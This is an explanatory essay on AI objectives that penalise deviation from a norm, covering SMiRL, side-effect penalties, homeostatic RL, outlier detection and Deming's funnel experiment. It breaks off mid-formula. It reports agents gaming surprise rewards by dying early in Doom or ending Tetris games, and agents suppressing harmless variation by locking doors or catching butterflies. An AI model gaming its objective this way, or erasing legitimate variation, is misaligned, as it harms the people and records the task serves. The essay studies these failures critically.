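# How AI objectives that reduce anomalies can suppress legitimate variation

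## Norms, outliers and objectives that reduce deviation

Many AI systems have objectives that reward closeness to a norm. The norm may be a target value, a state of the world that the system can predict, or a distribution of outputs that designers want a model to reproduce. These objectives help catch faulty data, keep simulated robots upright, and stop agents from damaging their surroundings. But much of what lies far from a norm is harmless, and some of it is the most informative part of the data. Distance alone doesn't distinguish these deviations from faults, so an objective based only on distance can suppress them too.

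Suppose an AI data-cleaning agent has to reduce anomalies in the readings from a network of radiation monitors, with no verified copy to check them against. A sudden spike may come from a failing sensor or from radiation. Replacing it with a typical value makes the table tidier either way, but if the spike came from radiation, the agent has erased the kind of reading the network exists to record. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, tested cleaning agents on radiation, clinical and credit records, and proposed the principle that an agent should never change a value merely because it is unusual.

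Here, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, often partly random, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. The objective is the quantity that training or instruction pushes the system to maximize or minimize, typically the total reward over time.

### Three ways to write the objective

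The most direct form subtracts a penalty for distance from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use it for agents that should finish a job without needless damage:

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state that results from the agent's action, and b is the baseline state that the designer compares it with. The deviation d is the measured distance between s and b, and β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for it. The paper's examples are a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room loses little time by walking around a vase, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase. An agent making an omelette breaks the eggs because the task reward outweighs the penalty. If b is a fixed number, such as a temperature setting, the same formula covers a thermostat.

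A designer can also take the norm from probability. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, train agents with the reward

reward = log p(s)

where p is a model of how likely each state is, fitted to the states that the agent has met so far. The negative of this number, −log p(s), is the surprise. With natural logarithms, a state with even odds has a surprise of 0.69 and a one-in-a-hundred state has a surprise of 4.6. Nobody has to choose a target, because the agent's own history supplies one. And if p happens to be a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the surprise works out as (s − m)²/2σ² plus a constant, which is a distance penalty again, with the average of past experience as the baseline.

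Distribution matching compares whole distributions instead of single states. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler):

KL(q ‖ p) = the sum, over all outputs x, of q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

In this formula, q(x) is how often the system produces x, and p(x) is how often x appears in the target distribution. The divergence is zero only when q and p agree everywhere, and swapping them generally changes its value.

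The surprise reward and distribution matching look like near relations, and a short identity connects them:

average surprise = entropy of q + KL(q ‖ p)

Entropy is a measure of how spread out q is. The extra term matters a good deal for legitimate variation. Suppose that a village hall is quiet on 70% of days and busy on 30%, and that p has these odds exactly right. An agent that leaves the hall alone has an average surprise of 0.61 and a divergence of zero. If it locks the doors, so that every day is quiet, its average surprise falls to 0.36, while its divergence rises from zero to 0.36. So the surprise reward pays for the locked doors and distribution matching charges for them, even though both start from the same norm and the norm is accurate. (An agent of the kind that Berseth and colleagues train would go on to refit p to the quiet days, and its surprise would drop further, towards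 zero.)

### Usual, aimed at, right

Each of these formulas includes a norm, which people define differently, as what is usual, what somebody is aiming for, or what is right.

A process's usual result can differ from its target. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) describes a classroom exercise he ran with engineering students using a toy catapult. The target was 80 inches, but the catapult averaged about 82 when left alone. Neither distance is right in any deeper sense, since nobody needs the ball to land in a particular place. The "usual" result is also ambiguous, because it could reasonably refer to the mean, the median or the mode. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that the mean and the mode of a language model's outputs can be far apart when the distribution has a heavy tail.

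What is usual can be far from what is right. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day and, separately, for the ideal number. The answers averaged 3.36 and 1.85 hours. For lies told in a week, they were 8.46 and zero. The researchers then asked for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories it fell on the ideal side of the average, which they interpret as a pull towards the ideal. This last result is shaky because some of the spontaneous numbers make no sense as answers, such as 3.7 calories in a day. But it is reasonable to worry that somebody who asks a model what is normal may get a blend of how things are and how they ought to be.

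People also blend what is common with what is right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements, distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad". It also cites evidence that people are more likely to say that one should avoid an action when they believe that most others avoid it.

The discovery of the ozone hole shows what can happen when typical values are assumed to be correct. In the early 1980s, NASA's software for estimating ozone from satellite measurements relied on reference profiles that ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, and it flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. When NASA processed the data for the Antarctic spring of 1983, in June 1984, the software rejected many readings. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters,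 2018) reports that the team then compared them with data from the trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported normal-looking values about twice as high. The station's values were wrong, probably because of an operator's error, and its scientists later retracted them. Many textbooks say the software hid the hole until British scientists published their findings in May 1985. Bhartia and McPeters, who were on the NASA team and have a stake in the matter, reply that staff noticed the flags within hours and lost months only because they lacked good data for comparison. On their account, the flags worked because they prompted people to investigate the readings and did not settle whether the readings were correct.

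*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns people who prepare data that whoever defines an outlier is deciding what counts as normal. An outlier can be accurate. A benign outlier is a case far from the norm that involves no fault and that the people concerned would want to keep. Legitimate variation is a wider category that covers harmless, informative or valued differences, whether or not any single case stands out. *FairOD* (2020), a paper on fairness in outlier detection, describes how detectors confuse social minorities with statistical ones. Members of a small group get higher outlier scores as the other group grows relative to theirs, and if police act on the scores, they stop more people from the small group.

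### Common causes, special causes and two mistakes

Quality engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Labs, divided the causes of variation into chance causes and assignable causes, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming later popularised the names common cause and special cause. Common-cause variation comes from a stable process as a whole. *Uses of Shewhart Charts*, a SAS software guide, lists poor product design and excessive humidity among its examples. Special-cause variation has a specific, identifiable source, such as one machine failing or a clerk writing down a measurement wrongly. In Shraim's exercise, one launch fell short at 74 inches because a student's hand had slipped.

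Shewhart saw that an engineer could react to common-cause variation as though it had a special cause, or overlook a special cause by putting it down to ordinary variation. Reducing the risk of one mistake increases the risk of the other, so he looked for a rule that would keep the losses from both reasonably low. He developed the control chart, which plots results in order, with limits three standard deviations either side of the average. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. In the catapult exercise, the lower limit was 76.5 inches, and the slipped launch fell below it.

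A special cause is different from a fault. Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* quotes Deming: "A process may be stable, yet turn out faulty items and mistakes." The remedy in that case is to redesign the process, since no single bad item has a cause of its own. A special cause can also be harmless. *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026) describes an automated monitor that raises incidents the first few times a harmless nightly computer job runs. The load on the machines has a specific, findable source, but there is nothing to fix. After enough nights the monitor stops raising incidents about the job, though a sudden spike, a steady drift or trouble in a related service will trigger it again. Engineers can use Shewhart's distinction to decide where to look for the cause of a variation,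 but not to decide whether the variation should be removed.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector can flag mostly sound cases when faults are rare. Suppose an inspector measures 10,000 items, of which 10 are faulty, and the measurements of the 9,990 sound items follow a normal distribution. If the inspector flags every item more than three standard deviations from the mean of that distribution, and this catches all 10 faulty items, it also flags about 0.27% of the sound ones. That is about 27 items, so 73% of the 37 flags are false. If the inspector tightens the limits to two standard deviations, they flag about 4.55% of the sound items, or roughly 455, and 98% of the flags are false.

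The detector is working correctly in both cases. Sound items outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny fraction of the sound items is enough to outnumber the faulty ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were faulty and the detector still caught every one, limits at three standard deviations would also flag only about 24 sound items, and about 2% of the flags would be false.

Something similar happens when AI developers decontaminate training data by removing items that resemble test questions, so that a model cannot pass a test by having seen the answers. The detector looks for closeness to a test question rather than distance from an average, but loose limits cause the same problem. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) reviewed samples of the items that different policies removed from a pool of about 1.67 million. At a loose similarity threshold of 0.80, 88% of the sampled removals were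 mistakes. The figure was 20% at a threshold of 0.95 and 25% at the stricter threshold of 0.98. These rates describe the samples and may not hold for the whole pool. The loose threshold removed more than twelve times as many items as an existing policy that also required each match to pass a separate judgement.

In some datasets, most extreme values are errors. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used software to extract the properties of materials from published papers, where a lost decimal point or a confused unit is common. Of 112 values that their system had accepted from three papers, 30 turned out to be defective. In a separate benchmark, where they knew which values were wrong, errors made up 89% of the twenty largest values before cleaning, so someone searching that data for the best material would mostly find errors. Whether an extreme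 value is likely to be an error depends heavily on how common errors are and whether they tend to produce extreme values, and neither can be determined from the value's distance from the norm. Their system therefore deletes nothing silently and records a reason for every value it holds, repairs or rejects, so that a person can reverse the decision.

### Tampering and suppression

What happens when an agent acts on its false flags? There are two failures here, and they call for different protection.

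Tampering is the adjustment of a stable process in response to its ordinary variation, which makes the output vary more. It puts the first of Shewhart's mistakes into practice. Deming demonstrated this with his funnel experiment, and Shraim's students demonstrated it with the catapult. When they left the settings alone, the distance between the upper and lower control limits was 11.1 inches. When they adjusted the catapult to chase the 80-inch target, the distance grew to 28.1 inches. It fell to 8.9 inches after they went back to fixed settings, held the frame steady and agreed on one way of releasing the ball. The results come from one team of three volunteers, so the exact figures mean little, but variation increased with tampering, as Deming's theory predicts.

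Suppression lowers the measured deviation by removing or altering legitimate variation. In the earlier example of the inspector with limits at two standard deviations, if an agent throws away all 465 flagged items, the standard deviation of the remaining sound items is about 12% smaller than before, and the faults are gone too. The agent has done well by any measure of spread, but it has destroyed 455 sound items to get rid of 10 bad ones. Interference, in which an agent prevents harmless changes that it did not cause, is suppression carried out on the world instead of on a table of data.

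Tampering increases the variation that the objective is meant to reduce. Anyone who keeps a control chart can see this, and an agent that learns from its reward has a reason to stop, because the extra variation lowers its reward. But suppressing legitimate variation improves the objective's score, so better optimisation should produce more suppression.

Detecting suppression requires a second measure. Fadlallah planted five valid but unusual signals in each test dataset, alongside 30 or so deliberate errors. The simplest system, a set of fixed checks with no language model, found the most errors overall, but 6.4% of its repairs changed cases it should have left alone. The most cautious agent did no damage because it made no repairs, which gives some idea of how hard it is to correct errors without suppressing valid variation. It is hard to say how well the agents protected the planted signals,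 because the score counts only signals that an agent noticed, so a score of zero may just mean that it noticed none. The experiment was also small and used a modest model.

There are four main views of how an objective should treat deviation. Berseth and colleagues treat low surprise as a goal in itself, at least in a world that keeps disrupting the agent. In the tradition of Shewhart and Deming, a system should correct a deviation only when the evidence warrants it. Krakovna and colleagues would count only the changes that the agent causes. Researchers who want meaningful diversity in the output of language models see some of the differences that a norm would remove as part of the goal.

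## The case for training an agent to minimize surprise

An animal that does nothing gets cold and hungry, and eventually a predator eats it. Berseth and colleagues describe much of human life as resistance to such disruption, as when people build houses and bring in water, food and power so that heat, cold and storms disturb them less. The researchers argue that an artificial agent could learn useful behaviour by trying to keep its own surroundings predictable. When disruptions occur whether or not the agent acts, it can do this only by acting skilfully. Rewarding predictability should therefore teach it skills without anyone having to describe them.

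Earlier researchers who trained agents without a task reward had mostly rewarded novelty instead. That works well in many video games, where nothing new happens until the player does something purposeful, but it works badly in an unstable world, where an agent can get plenty of novelty by standing still while its surroundings become disordered. An agent rewarded for predictability can still have reason to enter unfamiliar states. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot exposed to changing weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but its total surprise is lower because it then spends a long time in steady conditions indoors.

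The argument is strongest for a body or machine that works only within a narrow range of conditions. A walking robot has few ways to be upright and many ways to be on the floor, so most unusual states are bad. Whether low surprise is a good goal elsewhere depends mostly on how much of the variation in the agent's world is harmful.

### How SMiRL works

The algorithm, SMiRL (for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), trains an agent over many episodes. An episode is one run of a game or simulation, and each step of it goes as follows:

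1. The agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
2. The agent receives the reward log p(new state), with p fitted only to the episode so far.
3. The algorithm adds the new state to its record of the episode and refits p, choosing the parameters that make the recorded states most probable.

After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts the policy to earn more total reward.

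The models can be very simple. For Tetris, p holds one number for each square of the board: the fraction of steps so far on which a block filled it. If a square has been empty on nine steps out of ten, finding it empty again costs the agent 0.11 and finding it full costs 2.30. The surprise of the whole board is the total over its squares. For a simulated robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously, p is a separate bell curve for each measurement. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

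reward = − the sum, over all measurements, of ( log σ + (s − m)² / 2σ² )

where s is the new value of the measurement, and m and σ are its mean and standard deviation in the record.

Because of refitting, the same Tetris board may earn a low reward early in an episode and a high one later, and an agent that saw only the board couldn't tell why. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the agent the model's parameters and the step number along with the state. The reward then depends only on things the agent can observe, as standard learning methods require. The agent can also account for how its actions will change the model, and accept a surprising state now if that will make later states more probable.

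### What the agents learned

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL with small neural networks in simple simulations. The agents played Tetris on a narrow board, dodged fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, and fled from enemies through a haunted house. Others controlled a two-dimensional humanoid that had to stay up at the edge of a cliff, on a backward-moving treadmill, or on a pedestal while the simulator threw boxes at it. For comparison, the researchers trained some agents to seek novelty, using two different methods, and others to maximize the true task reward.

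In Tetris, the SMiRL agent eventually stopped losing, matching an agent that was penalized for every loss. Clearing rows keeps the board close to its usual, mostly empty state. Agents trained to seek novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell as training went on. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs and to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, where novelty-seeking agents jumped off. But SMiRL needed an added reward for novelty to produce a good walking gait on a treadmill, and a similar bonus to discover the safe room in a haunted house. With that bonus, the agent experienced more surprise early on, while it searched for doors that moved between episodes, and much less afterwards.

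The researchers also measured how unstable these worlds were by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. In Tetris, an agent acting at random had an entropy of 17.1. Seeking novelty raised it only to 18.6, while SMiRL lowered it to 5.2. In the Atari game Berzerk, the figures were 180.0 for random play, 197.2 for novelty seeking and 177.1 for SMiRL, so there was little disorder to remove. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason, and they chose their main test environments because they were unstable. Their results are good evidence that minimizing surprise teaches skills where the premise holds. They are little evidence about how it affects harmless variation, because these worlds contain hardly any; in Doom, for example, the player wants to avoid the fireballs.

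The agents also learned to be predictable without playing well. In Doom, they learned to get killed as soon as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar opening scene. The researchers had to turn on the game's invincibility setting during training. In Tetris, the agents ended games early by stacking pieces in a single tower, until the researchers let the episode and its record continue after the board reset. So at least some of the self-preservation in these results depended on the researchers' changes to the training setup.

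### The dark room

Critics of Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory in neuroscience, had already raised a similar problem. The principle holds that living things act to minimize free energy, an upper bound on their surprise. But an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise could find a dark, empty room and stay there, and most animals don't. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*.

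Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. The sensations in a dark room have low entropy, which he writes H(s), but the animal minimizes H(s | m), its average surprise given the model m that it embodies. Suppose an animal's model gives a dark, silent hour a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among twenty kinds of lit and busy hour. A dark hour then has a surprise of 4.6, and each busy one 3.0. The animal is less surprised outside, even though life outside varies and the room never changes. Cave-dwelling species, which have evolved to expect the dark, stay in it.

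Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, doubt that this explains much. They argue that hunger is highly predictable to an animal in a dark room, so it won't drive the animal out. And if people leave because they predict that they will leave, the theory can accommodate any behaviour. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body are innate and held with high precision, meaning that they carry a lot of weight against contrary evidence. Seth, Millidge and colleagues add in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimizing surprise over the long run needs information, so it has a reason to explore. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a room with a drip and a thermostat that meets every bodily expectation, and point out that people would still leave. If the theory then credits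 people with optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, they say, it has reintroduced desires and called them predictions.

An engineer need not mind that last criticism, since there is nothing wrong with putting a designer's wishes into a model. The important issue for an artificial agent is where its model comes from. Friston's reply works only if the agent has expectations before it enters the dark room and keeps them while it is there. A plain SMiRL agent starts each episode with an empty record, so the longer it stays in the room, the less surprising the room becomes. If it spends 90 of its first 100 hours in the dark and the other ten spread across the twenty kinds of busy hour, a dark hour has a surprise of 0.11 and a busy one about 5.3.

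The reply doesn't carry over to an agent whose only norm is its own recent history. Berseth and colleagues draw much the same contrast between methods in Friston's tradition, which often write the task into a fixed prior, and SMiRL, which estimates its distribution from the states it visits. SMiRL's reward also lacks a term for gaining information, which Seth and colleagues rely on. A SMiRL agent stays active mainly because its environment has no quiet place where it could settle.

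A designer can supply some expectations by seeding the record with examples. When Berseth and colleagues put a picture of a checkerboard into the Tetris record, the agent arranged its blocks to match. They seeded a walking robot's record with eight recorded walks of 256 steps each. But the agent keeps adding its own states to the record, and after 2,048 steps those states would make up half of it.

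### Giving the agent a set point

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives the agent a norm that it cannot dilute. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced the theory in 2011 to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review it as proponents. Each internal variable, such as hydration or temperature, has a set point. The agent's drive is the distance of its internal state from all the set points together, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

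reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its drive, measured as straight-line distance, is 5. A meal of 3 units lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. If the agent had not been thirsty, the same meal would have earned a reward of 3, and a second helping would have earned −3.

Maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing deviation, provided that the agent discounts the future. If it multiplies rewards by a factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay, the sums collapse to

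total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it earns the most reward by keeping later drives low. Without discounting (γ = 1), the last term would vanish, and a slow return to the set point would earn as much reward as a quick one.

The agent can tolerate some deviations for a while. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, the agent learned to shiver when a bell signaled coming cold. It overheated slightly for a while to avoid a larger drop in body temperature later.

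The original theory had its own version of the dark-room problem, because an agent's internal state changed only when the agent acted, so it could reach the set point once and then stop. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues made the internal state drift by itself, so the agent had to keep finding resources and resting. Their simulated agent learned where to find what it lacked, although its world was small and had no random events. Yoshida and colleagues report that later versions have handled camera images and run on real robots.

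The main advantage for legitimate variation is that the agent's drive depends only on internal variables. Changes in the weather or among the neighbours don't affect the drive directly, so the agent has a reason to interfere only when they affect something it regulates. This may still happen often. For example, an agent that regulates its own temperature benefits from keeping out visitors who leave the door open.

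### Agents that switch between seeking and avoiding surprise

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, took another way out of the dark room. Before each episode, their agent chooses whether to receive SMiRL's reward or its negative. A bandit algorithm, which learns from trial and error which option pays best, makes the choice using this feedback:

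feedback = | (H of the agent − H of a random agent) / H of a random agent |

Here H is the entropy of the model of visited states at the end of an episode. A random agent can't respond to what it observes, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the trained agent is controlling its world. Earlier researchers combined the two motives but switched between them after fixed intervals.

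Two small games show why an agent might need both to avoid surprise and to seek it. In an unchanging maze, an agent that only avoids surprise stands still, which is the dark room problem in practice, while an agent that seeks surprise finds the goal. In the other game, butterflies move at random. The surprise seeker leaves them alone, and the surprise avoider catches them because each catch makes the scene less varied. The game awards a point for every catch, so this suppression of variation looks like success. But the agent never sees the points, and it would also catch butterflies in a nature reserve, where they should be left alone.

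The adaptive agent found the goal in the maze and learned to survive in Tetris. On a large map, it also caught more than half the butterflies, but on a small map or a crowded large one, it avoided them. A random agent bumps into most of the butterflies on those maps, so the adaptive agent could change entropy at least as much by avoiding them. Whether the butterflies survive therefore depends on what random movement would have done to them, regardless of whether anyone wants them.

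Results in other games were mixed. In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's points. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, skilled play and random play produced similar entropy, so the agent could learn little from entropy. In the full version of Freeway, the adaptive agent did slightly better than the surprise seeker, and the surprise avoider scored nothing. Hugessen and colleagues showed that an agent can learn whether to raise or lower the entropy of its environment, but they gave it no way to tell harmless variation from harmful variation.

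### What the agent observes

A designer can partly control this by choosing what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding some kinds of observation changes how surprised an agent will be, and suggest that designers could specify tasks this way. If the agent in charge of the village hall described earlier could observe only whether the roof leaked, a crowd would not surprise it, and it would have no reason to lock the doors.

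The form of the model also matters, because a pattern that the model can't represent can't surprise the agent. SMiRL's Tetris model, for example, treats every square separately. Suppose two squares have each been full half the time, but never both at once. The model still gives "both full" a probability of 0.25 and a surprise of 1.39, the same as the arrangements the agent has seen.

Thornton argues against Friston with four imaginary camera robots at a football match. All four minimize surprise and see a pink blob in one corner of the picture. The first judges images by how light falls on solid objects, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. The second uses the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognizes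 a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy, but the robot that does nothing already has very low surprise. Clark seems right to object, in the same debate, that somebody must first decide what job the robots are for. The debate does not settle the matter.

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, chose observations so that stability for people became part of the objective. Their agent sets hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers, who shift their consumption in response. It observes how much electricity the workers use in each hour of the day, so an hour is surprising when they use more or less than usual. The researchers wanted the workers to adjust their habits within a stable system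 and not have to make sense of an unstable one. They trained the agent on

reward = energy reward + α × SMiRL reward

Of the values tested, an α of 0.12 worked best. Consumption was steadier from day to day, and the agent reached the same energy reward as one trained without SMiRL in roughly half as many steps. At 0.01, adding SMiRL made no real difference. At 0.25 and above, the agent did worse than without it, perhaps because it explored too little.

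The agent also moved much of the consumption into a tall peak just before the expensive hours, which would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the simulation, which didn't penalize peaks. The peak also shows that a regular pattern can be a bad one, because a spike at the same time every day is not surprising. We can't learn from the simulation whether real workers would welcome the steadiness. Someone who stays late to finish a project adds to the surprise, even with a good reason.

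### A norm that tightens itself

An agent that learns what is normal from a world it is already correcting can come to treat a narrower range as normal. For example, an inspector might check a batch of sound items whose measurements follow a normal distribution. The inspector discards every item more than two standard deviations from the mean, then applies the rule again using the smaller standard deviation of the items that remain. Every discarded item is a loss, because none of them were faulty.

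| Round | Limits, in original units | Standard deviation of what remains | Total discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.00 | 0.88 | 4.6% |
| 2 | ±1.76 | 0.82 | 7.9% |
| 3 | ±1.64 | 0.79 | 10.0% |

If the inspector had set the limits once and kept them, the loss would have stayed under 5%. Because the inspector re-estimates them each round, the loss approaches 15%, and the standard deviation settles at about 0.73. With slightly stricter limits, less than about 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, the process never settles and eventually discards almost everything. The inspector applies the same rule throughout, and the data seem to justify it each round.

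SMiRL resembles this in some respects. It fits its model to states that the agent's own actions helped to produce. As those states become more alike, σ shrinks and the same departure from the mean brings a larger penalty. The penalty for a departure of one unit is 0.5 when σ is 1 and 0.8 when σ is 0.79. The log σ term also rewards a smaller σ directly. For continuous measurements this reward has no upper limit, so the agent can always gain more by reducing variation further.

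SMiRL records surprising states along with all the others. Each one widens the bell curve fitted to the record, which makes the agent more tolerant for the rest of the episode. The record is then reset for the next episode. The narrowing comes from the policy, which carries over between episodes. The agent learns to prevent surprising states, so few of them enter the record. Berseth and colleagues call surprise minimization without episodes a promising research direction. Such an agent would lose the protection of regular resets, and its norm would increasingly come from an environment it had already made less surprising.

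A designer could fit the model only once, to data from before the agent began to act. This would stop the norm from tightening, but the norm could go out of date when the world changes for good reasons. The agent would also still suppress legitimate variation, since the agent in the village hall had a reason to lock the doors even when its norm was accurate.

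## When correcting a process adds variation and when it removes it

An agent that minimizes surprise is penalized for every departure from its norm, whatever the cause. Engineers in the tradition of Shewhart and Deming are more cautious about correcting departures, because corrections can do harm even when the norm is right, the measurements are accurate and the variation is useless. According to *Exponentially weighted moving average and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control*, Shewhart developed the control chart after he was approached by the managers of a Western Electric plant, who knew that adjusting their processes often made matters worse.

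Deming warned against adjusting a stable process to make up for its last result. The statistician George Box and the chemical engineer John MacGregor replied that most real processes drift, and that leaving a drifting process alone is worse still. These claims concern different kinds of process, and a short formula covers both.

### The funnel experiment

An operator holds a funnel over a sheet of paper with a target on it, drops a marble through the funnel and marks where the marble stops. As the Deming Institute describes it, the objective is to get the marble to stop as close to the target as possible. Marbles dropped from the same position stop in different places, so the operator may be tempted to help by moving the funnel. Deming, who credited the demonstration to the statistician Lloyd Nelson, compared four rules, which Olsen sets out in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (2007):

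1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Measure how far the marble stopped from the target, and move the funnel that far in the opposite direction from where it is now.
3. Measure the same error, but place the funnel that far from the target, on the opposite side.
4. Place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Olsen teaches the experiment to business students with a toy dart gun and a line on the blackboard. When the first dart lands to the right of the line, some of the class tell the shooter to aim further left, but someone who has done some rifle shooting usually disagrees.

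The mathematics is simplest in one dimension. Let f be the position of the funnel and z the place where the marble stops, both measured from the target, and let e be the scatter that the drop adds:

z = f + e

The scatter has mean zero and variance s². It is independent from one drop to the next, so earlier drops don't help predict it.

Under Rule 1, f stays at zero, so z is just e and its variance is s².

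Under Rule 2, the operator moves the funnel from f to f − z. Since z = f + e, the new position is −e. The old position cancels out, and the next marble stops at

next z = next e − last e

The last error would not have affected the next drop, but the operator's correction carries it over. Because the two scatters are independent, their variances add up to 2s², and the standard deviation rises by 41%.

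Under Rule 3, the new position is −z. Part of the last error came from the funnel's own position, but the operator ignores this, so nothing cancels:

next z = next e − last z = next e − last e + the e before that − …

The series includes every drop back to the first, so the variance after n drops is n·s². The sign flips at every drop, so the marble tends to land on alternate sides of the target, and its swings tend to grow wider.

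The minus sign in Rule 3 is easy to leave out. In *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, Reshef states the rule correctly but then gives an example that puts the funnel n inches from the target without specifying a direction. Someone who puts the funnel on the same side as the marble is following Rule 4 instead.

Under Rule 4, the new position is z itself, so each marble adds its scatter to the place where the last one stopped:

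next z = last z + next e

This is a random walk, with nothing pulling the marble back toward the target. The variance after n drops is also n·s², so by the hundredth drop the marble typically lands ten times as far from the target as it would under Rule 1.

Reshef reproduces fifteen drops from one of Deming's books, with the same scatter under each rule. The mean squared errors here are calculated from those results.

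| Rule | Where marbles 2 to 8 stopped | Furthest from target in 15 drops | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave it alone | −3, 3, 2, 5, −5, 2, 2 | 5 | 7.6 |
| 2. Correct from the current position | −3, 6, −1, 3, −10, 7, 0 | 10 | 20.7 |
| 3. Correct from the target | −3, 6, −4, 9, −14, 16, −14 | 16 | 84.7 |
| 4. Follow the last marble | −3, 0, 2, 7, 2, 4, 6 | 7 | 17.8 |

Rule 2's error here is 2.7 times that of Rule 1, instead of the predicted two times. The run is short enough for one unlucky pair of drops to make a big difference, as when a scatter of 5 followed by one of −5 put the marble 10 units out. Rule 4 looks fairly harmless here only because scatters of opposite sign happened to cancel. Over a long run it would do as badly as Rule 3.

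Olsen's example of Rule 4 is an operator who tries to match the colour of each piece to the previous piece instead of the original sample. The operator's norm is then the latest output, so it drifts with the process. An agent that learns its norm from everything it has seen so far is better protected against this drift. If the operator aimed the funnel at the average position of all the earlier marbles, the nth marble would shift that average by only e/n. The funnel would therefore settle down, but typically about 1.3 standard deviations of the scatter away from the target.

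### Processes that drift

MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, agrees that active control can increase variance in situations like Deming's. But he argues that such situations don't often occur in the continuous process industries, where engineers had by then used active control for decades with excellent results.

Box (1991) concludes in *Quality Improvement* that any process left to itself will drift from its initial state, and that keeping one stable is unnatural and takes a great deal of effort. He points out that machine parts wear and lose their adjustment, and that operators forget things, change how they work and fail to tell each other. Kacker and Zhang, in *On-Line Process Control*, also hold that manufacturing and measurement processes are usually unstable in their natural state.

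Deming acknowledged that no process is "steady and unwavering" except in artificial demonstrations with random numbers, as quoted in Shi's (2012) *Feedforward Control and Process Improvement for Some Time Series Disturbance Models*. Box thought that engineers should always try hard to find and remove the causes of variation before they resort to adjustment. The remaining dispute is over how to handle drift when nobody can find the cause, or when the cause, such as the weather or the quality of raw materials, would cost too much to remove. Box compares adjustment in these cases to steering a car. A driver corrects course without waiting for proof that the car has left the middle of the lane, and without trying to eliminate bends and crosswinds.

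His main example is a factory process that deposits a very thin film of metal. The target thickness was 80 units, and in 100 readings the uncorrected process wandered far from it. Other efforts to stabilize it had failed. Box gives the operator a chart for converting each reading into a change in the deposition rate, which works in three steps:

1. The operator reads the thickness. The second reading was 92, which is 12 units too thick.
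2. The chart calls for a deposition rate two units lower.
3. Each unit of deposition rate changes the thickness by 1.2 units, so the correction takes 2.4 units off the next reading, and the operator repeats the procedure.

The operator tries to cancel a fifth of each error. This fraction, called the gain, is 0.2 here and 1 in Rule 2 of the funnel experiment. Using the chart on the 100 readings cuts the mean squared error by more than 80%.

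### One formula for both sides

The film and the funnel differ in how much of each disturbance lasts. Suppose every reading receives a new random shock a, with variance s², and a fraction L of each shock, called the drift share, stays in the process permanently. If L is 0.3 and a shock pushes a reading 10 units too high, 7 of those units are gone by the next reading and the other 3 remain. A drift share of 0 gives the funnel, where no shock carries over to the next drop. With a drift share of 1, every shock stays in full, and the uncorrected process is a random walk.

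Let m be the offset still in the process when the operator takes a reading, after all earlier shocks and corrections. The reading's error is m + a. The lasting part of the shock then adds L·a to the offset, and a correction with gain G takes away G times the error:

new m = m + L·a − G·(m + a) = (1 − G)·m + (L − G)·a

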